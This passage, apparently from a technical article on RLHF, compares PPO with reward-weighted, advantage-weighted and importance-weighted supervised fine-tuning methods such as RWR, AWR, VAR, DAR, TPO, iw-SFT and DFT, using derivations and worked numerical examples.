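Each sampled "party" lowers the value estimate, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage and is reinforced again. The logit of "wedding" grows without limit, although the rewards differ by only 0.5. Turner and Einhorn object that one kind of event should provide a finite amount of reinforcement.

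The jumping value estimate makes training less smooth but does not change where it ends up. The correct baseline is the expected reward $0.5 + 0.5p$, where $p$ is the probability of "wedding". With this baseline, the advantages at $p = 0.5$ are +0.25 for "wedding" and −0.25 for "party", so both updates favour "wedding". On average, the log-odds of "wedding" rise by $p(1-p)$ per episode. The jumping estimate gives the same average as long as $p$ changes little between episodes, because the last reward does not depend on the word the model is about to choose and is therefore also a valid baseline. Learning slows as $p$ approaches 1. The average rise per episode falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, and "wedding" needs roughly 1,000 episodes to reach 99.9%.

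The collapse therefore comes from the objective. If one answer scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that answer, and any method that maximizes expected reward will move toward that policy. One commenter on the post gives much the same diagnosis, attributing the oscillation to the value estimate's learning rate and denying that it causes the collapse.

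When a verifier gives many answers the same top score, the objective doesn't favor any of them over the others, but the updates favor those the policy already samples most. Suppose two right answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is on wrong ones. Both right answers have advantage +0.6, but the policy samples the first three times as often, so its logit rises by 0.18 per rollout on average and the other's by 0.06. The gap between them widens until the wrong answers have disappeared. Advantage updates can thus reduce variety even when the reward is the same for every right answer, which supports Turner and Einhorn's suspicion better than their own example does.

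Their remedy is to subtract the expected reward of the chosen word instead of the average over words. Once the model has learned each word's expected reward, every advantage is zero and the updates stop. In the example, the final probability of "wedding" is about 62%. They deliberately change the objective by using a baseline that depends on the choice being evaluated, which standard baselines avoid. They tested ordinary PPO and the modified version on a tiny transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary PPO quickly settled on the best strategy. The modified version kept mixing its moves, but its results varied across runs and it may have been drifting towards random play.

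The KL penalty in RLHF already does something similar. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that finds the two words equally likely, the score minus the penalty is 0.78 for both words when the probability of "wedding" is 62%. Both advantages are then zero, so ordinary updates stop at the same point as the modified ones. A smaller $\beta$ moves that point closer to "always wedding". Turner later noted that evidence from language models had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

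## The view that RLHF is reward-weighted supervised learning

On this view, RLHF is just supervised fine-tuning on examples weighted by reward. The policy writes answers, each answer gets a positive weight that grows with its reward, and the ordinary SFT loss fits the model to the weighted answers. PPO's advantages, ratios and clipping would then be an indirect way to get what weighted SFT can achieve directly. The argument rests on an old proof that fitting a model to reward-weighted samples raises the expected reward, and on a formula showing that the best policy under the RLHF objective is a reweighted copy of the reference model.

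### Reward weighting as expectation-maximization

In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a learning rule called the relative payoff procedure. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed conditions under which it is certain to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Gradient methods lack this guarantee because a gradient is reliable only for small steps. The proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that fits a model to partly hidden data by alternating between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model.

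For a language model the argument runs as follows. Let $u(y)$ be a positive number that grows with the reward of answer $y$, and treat it as proportional to the chance that $y$ succeeds. Suppose we learn that an answer succeeded, but not which one it was. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was $y$ is

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, u(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y')\, u(y')}$$

This is the inference step. The fitting step then maximizes the log-likelihood of answers drawn from $q$:

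$$\sum_y q(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[u]}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[ u(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \big]$$

The right-hand side is SFT on the policy's own answers with weights $u(y)$. To see why the fit cannot lower the expected weight, apply Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, u(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\, u(y)}{q(y)}$$

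The two sides are equal at the old policy, and the right-hand side depends on the new policy only through the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$. Since the right-hand side is a lower bound on the left, any change from the old policy that raises the weighted log-likelihood raises the left-hand side by at least as much as it raises the bound.

Suppose the four answers from the earlier example, with scores 3, 1, 0 and 0, are equally likely and the only ones possible. Their expected score is 1. Weights must be positive, and adding 1 to each score makes them so. Training then gives new probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, which raises the expected score to 1.75. Adding 10 instead gives 13 : 11 : 10 : 10 and raises it only to 1.14. The added constant would not affect a policy gradient with a baseline, but here it controls the speed of learning.

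Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned the idea into reward-weighted regression (RWR) and used it to control simulated robot arms. Their rewards had no lower limit, so adding a constant could not make them all positive, and they used an exponential weight instead. In their printed formula, $\tau \exp(-\tau r)$, the weight falls as $r$ rises, so $r$ acts as a cost. The robot's policy was a normal distribution around a predicted motor command. The log-probability of a command therefore depends on its squared distance from the prediction, which makes the weighted fit a least-squares regression, hence the name. An arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the known optimum.

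EM shows that each round helps, but not where the rounds lead. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that RWR approaches the best possible policy. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the remaining gap shrinks at least geometrically. The proof assumes that

- the policy can take any form, as if a table held a separate probability for every action in every state;
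- the expected returns are exact;
- rewards are positive and enter the weights without an exponential;
- every round uses actions from the latest policy;
- the starting policy gives every action a positive probability.

A language model meets the last condition because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. It fails the first because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its answers. Training on a sample of answers fails the second.

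Exponentiating the reward can change which policy is best when rewards are random. Peters and Schaal had assumed that any increasing transformation of the reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always earns a reward of 1. Another earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. With weights of $3^r$, the first action averages 3 and the second averages 11/3, so training favours the worse action. A reward model that always gives the same answer the same score avoids this problem. If an AI judge's scores varied from one run to the next, exponential weights would favour answers with erratic scores.

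### The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective

Exponential weights have a better justification in RLHF, where they follow from the KL penalty. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Since $r = \beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

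This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not sum to 1. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$ be their sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting $Z\,\pi^*$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. In the "wedding" and "party" example with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives "wedding" a probability of $e/(e + e^{0.5})$, which is the 62% at which the updates stopped. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, starts from the same formula.

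We cannot sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but we can fit a model to it. The divergence from $\pi^*$ to the model is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

and replacing $\pi^*$ by its formula turns the sum into an average over the reference model's answers:

$$\sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \frac{\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z} \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

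This is weighted SFT with weights that are all positive and average exactly 1. Because the answers come from a frozen model, a developer could in principle sample and score them once, then run an ordinary supervised job whose optimum is the same policy that PPO is meant to find. This is the strongest argument for the supervised view, and it is correct given unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$.

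### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, reach a similar loss from a different starting point. They take the policy $\mu$ that produced the data and look for a policy $\pi$ that improves on it. They estimate the improvement by the average advantage of $\pi$'s actions in the states that $\mu$ visits. The estimate is good only while $\pi$ stays close to $\mu$, so they limit the distance between them:

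$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \mu(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \epsilon$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ turns the limit into a penalty. In each state, the problem then has the form of the RLHF objective, with $A$ in place of $r$ and $\mu$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its solution is

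$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \mu(a \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Fitting a network to this target gives advantage-weighted regression (AWR):

$$L_{\text{AWR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s, a \sim \mu}\left[ \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

Peng and colleagues leave out $Z(s)$ and hold $\beta$ fixed instead of solving for it. They also cap the weights, because a large advantage can otherwise make the gradient explode.

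The penalty in AWR keeps the policy close to the policy that generated the data, which changes each round. If each round fits its target exactly and uses only fresh answers, the policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(kr/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. Ten rounds at $\beta = 10$ therefore give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 1$, and with further rounds the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1. The AWR penalty limits how far the policy moves per batch, as clipping does in PPO. To reproduce RLHF, the KL penalty relative to the fixed reference must be added separately, for instance as part of the reward.

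### What changes when the advantage replaces the reward

Within a single prompt, nothing changes. The advantage is $r - V$, and the factor $\exp(-V/\beta)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the weights become shares. In the four-answer example, the weights from raw scores at $\beta = 1$ are 20.1, 2.72, 1 and 1. The weights from the advantages +2, 0, −1 and −1 are 7.39, 1, 0.37 and 0.37. Both sets give the shares in the middle row:

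| β | Weights from advantages | Shares of the target | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49, 1, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 7.39, 1, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 2.54 |
| 0.5 | 54.6, 1, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002, 0.002 | 2.95 |

RWR and AWR can weight prompts very differently. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 10 and 9, and two answers to another score 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, RWR gives the first pair $e^9$ (about 8,100) times the total weight of the second. Under AWR, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 for both pairs, so the two prompts get equal total weight.

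This imbalance matters when a model cannot fit every prompt perfectly. Real models have limited capacity and training time, and RWR uses nearly all of both on prompts with high scores. The problem is worse in RLHF because the reward model's training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. The gap between 10 and 1 on different prompts may therefore mean nothing, but RWR would still turn it into a factor of thousands.

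AWR does not give every prompt the same total weight either. The four weights at $\beta = 1$ sum to 9.1, while the weights for four answers with identical scores would sum to 4. Dividing each prompt's weights by its $Z$ would remove the remaining difference.

Peng and colleagues tested the change on simulated robots. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, RWR scored 406, PPO 2,617 and AWR 5,813, and AWR beat PPO on all six tasks in that set. Unlike AWR, RWR also discards old data, but removing only the baseline from AWR still noticeably lowered its performance. AWR's margin over PPO is less secure, since it scored 0.78 to a highly tuned PPO's 0.76 on a humanoid learning a cartwheel. RWR scored 0.03 on the same task.

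### AWR's first step and PPO's first step

On fresh samples, $\mu$ is the current policy, and the AWR update is $\mathbb{E}[\exp(A/\beta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. When $A/\beta$ is small, $\exp(A/\beta)$ is close to $1 + A/\beta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ e^{A/\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right]$$

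The first term is zero by the same identity that justifies subtracting a baseline. The second is the policy gradient times $1/\beta$, which is PPO's first step with a different learning rate. AWR therefore lowers the probability of bad answers even though no weight is negative. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so an answer with a below-average weight loses probability when the update raises the probability of answers with larger weights.

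The approximation is worse at low temperatures, where the update favors the best answer at the expense of all the others, including average ones. Suppose there are only four possible answers, all equally likely, so that each logit changes by the answer's weight minus the average weight. At $\beta = 10$, multiplying the changes by 10 to remove the factor $1/\beta$ gives +2.14, −0.08, −1.03 and −1.03, close to the advantages of +2, 0, −1 and −1. At $\beta = 1$, the changes are +5.11, −1.28, −1.91 and −1.91. The second answer's logit now falls about two-thirds as much as those of the bad answers, whereas PPO would leave it alone because the answer is exactly average.

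### Where weighted SFT and PPO part

The constant term in the expansion vanishes on average, but not in any one batch. Return to the version of the example in which the policy gives each of the four sampled answers probability 0.1 and spreads 0.6 over answers it did not sample:

| Update | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score 0 | Unsampled, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's first step | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
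| AWR, β = 1 | +6.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| AWR, β = 10, times 10 | +8.2 | +6.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 | −24.2 |

At $\beta = 10$, where AWR should closely match the policy gradient, the update raises the probability of all four sampled answers, including the two worst. These increases cancel when averaged over many batches, because every answer is in some batches and not in others, but in a single batch of four they are much larger than the signal. Raising $\beta$ brings AWR's average update closer to the policy gradient but makes individual updates noisier.

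When training takes many steps on one batch, the constant never cancels, because the samples stay the same while the policy changes. PPO stops raising the best answer's probability once it passes 0.12, but weighted SFT has no such limit. Its loss on this batch is lowest when the policy has memorized the batch, giving the four sampled answers probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 and all other answers zero.

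Peng and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They kept the 50,000 most recent samples and added about 2,000 per round. When they trained on only the latest data, performance fell and became less stable. They think this may reflect overfitting to a small dataset. Storing more samples made learning steadier but slower, since old data keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

The last difference, which remains even with unlimited samples, is the direction of the KL divergence. Because $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, maximizing PPO's objective minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to the target, $\text{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. Weighted SFT minimizes the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$. Both divergences are zero at $\pi^*$, so their minimizers differ only when the model cannot represent $\pi^*$.

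Suppose the target gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" probability 0.49 each, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 0.01 each, but the model can only choose its two words independently. The forward KL heavily penalizes giving low probability to outputs that are common under the target. Its best fit therefore chooses each of the two options half the time in each position, which makes half the outputs nonsense. The reverse KL heavily penalizes producing outputs that are rare under the target. It has two equally good best fits, one of which outputs "New York" about 95% of the time, nonsense about 5%, and "Los Angeles" almost never.

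Real language models condition on earlier words, so the example is exaggerated. A small model, or one trained only briefly, can still fail to match $\pi^*$ in subtler ways. Weighted SFT then tends to keep variety but lose some quality, while PPO tends to do the opposite.

### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting

Three recent methods adapt these losses to language models. Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), from *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), follows the closed-form optimum most closely. It multiplies the SFT loss on each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. The derivation assumes that the answers come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but in practice VAR trains on stored answers from preference datasets. It therefore needs a reward model but no sampling. Du and colleagues also prefer VAR because it has no negative weights, though whether negative weights are useful is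 disputed.

The hard part is $Z(x)$, an average over every possible answer to the prompt. Du and colleagues estimate it from the $B = 8$ answers that happen to be in the same batch, most of which belong to other prompts:

$$\hat{Z}(x_i) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_i, y_j)}{\beta}\right) \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)$$

Given a prompt, an answer to a different question is usually far less probable than an answer of similar length to the right one, so the prompt's own answer can dominate this sum. If it does, $\exp(r/\beta)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the weight, leaving $8/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which does not depend on the reward. (This assumes the formula is implemented as printed; an implementation that averages log-probabilities over tokens would behave differently.) To check the estimate, Du and colleagues replaced it with one from eight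 answers per prompt sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average score over four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning was 68.3, compared with 68.4 before, so the choice of estimate hardly affected the results.

A second departure from the theory may matter more. For those benchmarks, Du and colleagues trained on only the best-rated of four stored answers to each prompt. With one answer per prompt, the weights can't rank answers against each other. Any positive weight leads, with enough training, to a policy that always gives that answer. The weights then control only how fast the model learns each prompt, while the reward determines which answer it learns through the earlier selection of the best of four.

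### Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, deal with AWR's lack of a fixed reference by using two KL penalties. One, with coefficient $\alpha$, holds the policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, with coefficient $\beta$, holds it near $\pi_t$, the policy that wrote the current answers. Write $\kappa = \alpha + \beta$ for the total penalty and $c = \alpha/\kappa$ for the reference's part of it. The optimum is then a blend of the two policies, tilted towards answers with high advantages:

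$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,c}\;\, \pi_t^{\,1-c}\;\, e^{A/\kappa}$$

Since the answers come from $\pi_t$, dividing by $\pi_t$ gives the weight for SFT:

$$w = \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_t} \right)^{c} e^{A/\kappa}$$

The first factor shrinks the weight of any answer that the policy already produces more often than the reference does. If each round fitted its target exactly, repeated rounds would settle where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$, which gives $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\alpha)$ up to normalization. This is the RLHF optimum with temperature $\alpha$, and $\beta$ affects only how quickly the policy reaches it. So in theory, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) is a complete supervised counterpart to PPO with a KL penalty.

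In practice, He and colleagues sample several answers per prompt, subtract the group's mean score from each answer's score, normalize the advantages over the batch and cap the final weight. DAR therefore needs fresh samples throughout training and either a reward model or another language model to score them.

In the ablation by He and colleagues, which capped weights at 20, $\alpha + \beta = 0.05$ worked best. At that setting, an answer one standard deviation above the mean has an uncapped weight of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, while an answer one standard deviation below has a weight near zero. Ignoring the reference factor, every answer more than 0.15 standard deviations above the mean hits the cap. DAR is then close to plain SFT on the above-average answers, and far from the range in which exponential weights approximate the policy gradient. They also report nearly the best performance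 with one answer per prompt, where no group mean is available and the method becomes reward-weighted. The baseline may therefore matter less here than in Peng and colleagues' robot experiments.

### Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, keeps the reweighted target but compares answers only within a group. For each prompt the policy writes $K$ answers, and a scorer rates them. Target Policy Optimization (TPO) standardizes the scores within the group, as GRPO does, to get $u_i$. It then rescales the answers' probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the group, which gives each answer a starting share $p_i^{\text{old}}$. Multiplying each starting share by an exponential weight gives its target share:

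$$q_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{u_i/\eta}\, p_i^{\text{old}}$$

Here $Z$ makes the target shares sum to 1, and the temperature $\eta$ is normally 1. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i^\theta$, where $p_i^\theta$ is the same rescaled probability under the current policy. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of answer $i$ is $p_i^\theta - q_i$. The update therefore raises the log-probability of answers below their target share, lowers it for answers above, and stops when the shares match.

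In the four-answer example, the standardized scores are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If the answers start out equally likely, the targets are 0.73, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.06, and the first push on each is +0.48, −0.11, −0.19 and −0.19. These sum to zero, so the answers outside the group stay where they are. This avoids AWR's problem with finite batches. AWR's loss on a batch is lowest only when the sampled answers hold all the probability, while TPO's is lowest whenever their relative probabilities match the targets, regardless of the group's total probability.

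Long answers may cause trouble for TPO because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The log-probabilities of two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by 20, in which case the less likely answer starts with a share of about two billionths. Even if that answer is right and the other wrong, the target raises its share only about sevenfold, so the gradient is almost zero. GRPO would give the two answers equal and opposite advantages.

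Each of these methods still needs the following:

| Method | What the weights are applied to | Fresh samples from the policy? | Reward model or other scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR | Answers from the current policy | Yes | Yes |
| AWR | Answers from recent policies, or a stored dataset | Usually | Yes |
| VAR | Stored answers | No | Yes |
| DAR | Answers from the current policy | Yes | Yes |
| TPO | Groups of answers from the current policy | Yes | Yes |

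### Experiments with Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour first examines how strongly each method updates the policy on easy and hard problems, computing the exact updates for problems with ten possible actions, one of them correct. On these problems, every method moves the policy in the same direction, and the methods differ only in a multiplier that can depend on the probability $p$ of the correct action. SFT on the correct action has a multiplier of 1 for every $p$. At $p = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.73 for TPO and 0.33 for GRPO, so TPO is closer to SFT than to GRPO on problems of this difficulty.

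The largest gaps between the methods appear when rewards are rare. In one test, a small transformer had to convert a sequence of binary tokens and earned a reward only if its whole output was right. With sequences of seven tokens and the same number of prompts for each method, the final error was 6.9% for TPO, 12.0% for PPO and 14.5% for GRPO. With ten tokens, it was 7.4% for TPO and 50.4% for GRPO, and PPO learned almost nothing. TPO and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt while PPO sampled one, but PPO still failed at ten tokens when given as many samples in total.

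To find the cause, Kaddour kept TPO's groups and standardized scores but used the scores as ordinary policy-gradient weights. The error at ten tokens was then above 99%. Leaving $p^{\text{old}}$ out of the target had the same effect, so both matching the proportions and including the starting probabilities contribute to TPO's result.

TPO's final error also stayed below 2.3% with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen. This much variation suggests that GRPO's settings were fragile on this task, and better settings might narrow some of the other gaps.

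On language models, the results depend on the task. Kaddour trained two models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with 16 answers per prompt, changing only the policy loss. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended at about 85–87%. On graph-colouring puzzles, TPO reached a training score of about 0.96 with both models, while GRPO reached 0.81 with one and stayed near zero for 300 steps with the other. The choice of loss seems to matter much only where correct answers are rare.

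Standardizing the scores magnifies tiny differences, as it does in GRPO. Kaddour's language-model tasks all had answers that a program could check, so they do not show how well TPO works with noisy preference scores.

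## The view that demonstrations need only better weights

Every method in the previous section needs something to score its training answers. A stronger view holds that a fixed set of demonstrations is enough, without a reward model or sampling, if the loss weights them correctly. Someone chose the demonstrations because they were good, so the dataset already contains a reward signal. If the reward is "match the demonstration", a developer can compute the exact gradient that reinforcement learning would estimate from samples. On this view, SFT falls short of reinforcement learning because its weights are wrong, and changing one line of code may fix that.

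### SFT on curated data as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat the curation as the reward. Suppose a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes candidate answers and curators keep the good ones. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for an answer they keep and 0 for one they discard. A new policy's expected reward is then the chance that its answer would be kept. Importance sampling expresses this as an average over the old policy's answers:

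$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y) \right]$$

This requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give some probability to every answer that $\pi_\theta$ can produce. For any positive $x$, $x \ge 1 + \log x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ R(y) \left( 1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right) \right] = c\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(y) \big] + \text{constant}$$

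where $D^+$ is the set of kept answers and $c$ is the fraction kept. The expectation on the right is the SFT objective, so SFT on curated data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. (The constant has no effect on training, but the bound is empty without it. Log-probabilities are never positive and expected reward is never negative, so the inequality would hold trivially.)

At $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two sides of the bound are equal and so are their gradients. The first SFT step on a model's own filtered answers is therefore a REINFORCE step with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. After that, the bound loosens. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. The demonstrator picks each equally often, so right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one among the successes, and SFT on those successes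 learns to pull right two-thirds of the time.

| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound that SFT maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (demonstrator) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (SFT's optimum) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |

SFT improves on the demonstrator and then stops at the top of the bound, although the expected reward keeps rising.

When curators also grade the answers they keep, the same argument justifies repeating the better ones. In robot-control experiments, Qin and Springenberg included the top 10% of attempts once, the top 5% a second time and the top 2% a third time, which is weighted SFT with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

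### Importance-weighted SFT

The bound loosens because it compares the new policy with a fixed one. Qin and Springenberg insert a second distribution $q$, which they are free to choose, and apply the same inequality to $\pi_\theta / q$:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y) \left( 1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)} \right) \right]$$

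This bound is tight when $q = \pi_\theta$. Dropping the terms that do not depend on $\theta$ leaves the loss of importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT):

$$L_{\text{iw-SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\left[ \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

If $q$ is the current policy, held constant while the gradient is taken, each step follows the true policy gradient. The weight is then the importance ratio PPO uses, with the 0/1 reward in place of the advantage.

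In the lever example, suppose each round of training fits the weighted data completely and then sets $q$ to the fitted policy. The odds of pulling right double each round, so its probability goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the expected reward rises to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. Reward-weighted regression produces the same rounds, but it draws fresh samples each time instead of reweighting the old ones by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy converges to always pulling right, although the kept data contain no failures. They do contain indirect evidence of the failures, because the demonstrator pulled both levers equally often but left pulls make up only a third of the successes.

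That inference depends on knowing how the demonstrator behaved. Suppose the demonstrator pulled left 80% of the time. Out of 100 pulls, curators would keep 40 left and 20 right. Dividing by the true frequencies gives 40/80 and 20/20, which are the correct success rates. If we wrongly assume that the demonstrator pulled each lever equally often, we get 40/50 and 20/50, and left looks twice as good as right. Training then converges on the left lever, which gives an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.67 for plain SFT and 0.6 for the demonstrator.

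Language-model developers rarely know $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on about 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. They could not obtain Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting model as the reference. Several models of similar size had given the traces similar total probabilities, but this shows only that those models resembled each other, and Gemini may have differed from all of them. With this reference, every weight starts near 1 and grows for the traces whose probability has risen most since training began. The loss then gives more weight to whatever the model learns fastest, and the lower-bound argument no longer guarantees that this is better.

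Long answers can also produce extreme ratios, because the ratios for single tokens are multiplied together. If every token in a 1,000-token trace becomes 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole trace is about $10^{21}$. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit the ratios for single tokens to between 0.2 and 1.8, damp their product, and let $q$ lag behind the current policy. These measures stabilize training but keep the weights closer to those of ordinary SFT.

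### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, need no reference policy. They rewrite the SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ as an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because, when we write the average as a sum over answers, only the term for $y^*$ is nonzero, and its probability cancels the denominator. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta$. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for SFT's poor generalization, because it gives the largest weights to the demonstrations the model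 finds least likely.

Multiplying the loss by $\pi_\theta$ cancels the factor. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) does this for each token separately:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)\big]\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg treats the probability as a fixed number during differentiation. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, DFT raises the probability of each demonstrated token, where SFT raises its log-probability. For a token with probability $p$, the upward push on its logit is $1 - p$ under SFT and $p(1 - p)$ under DFT:

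| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | DFT | SFT divided by DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

DFT almost ignores the unlikely tokens that SFT favours and pushes hardest at $p = 0.5$. (The mean baseline weights prompts in the same way, with the solve rate in place of the token's probability.)

The table also shows that the gradient with respect to the target logit never exceeds 1 in size, because the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ multiplies $\nabla \pi_\theta$, which itself shrinks in proportion to $\pi_\theta$. This corrects the claim by Wu and colleagues that the factor makes gradients excessively large, and the references to gradient explosion in some later papers. DFT changes how the updates are divided between likely and unlikely tokens.

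If there are two possible tokens and the steps are small, raising a demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many updates under DFT as under SFT. Starting from 0.0001, it takes almost 1,000 times as many.

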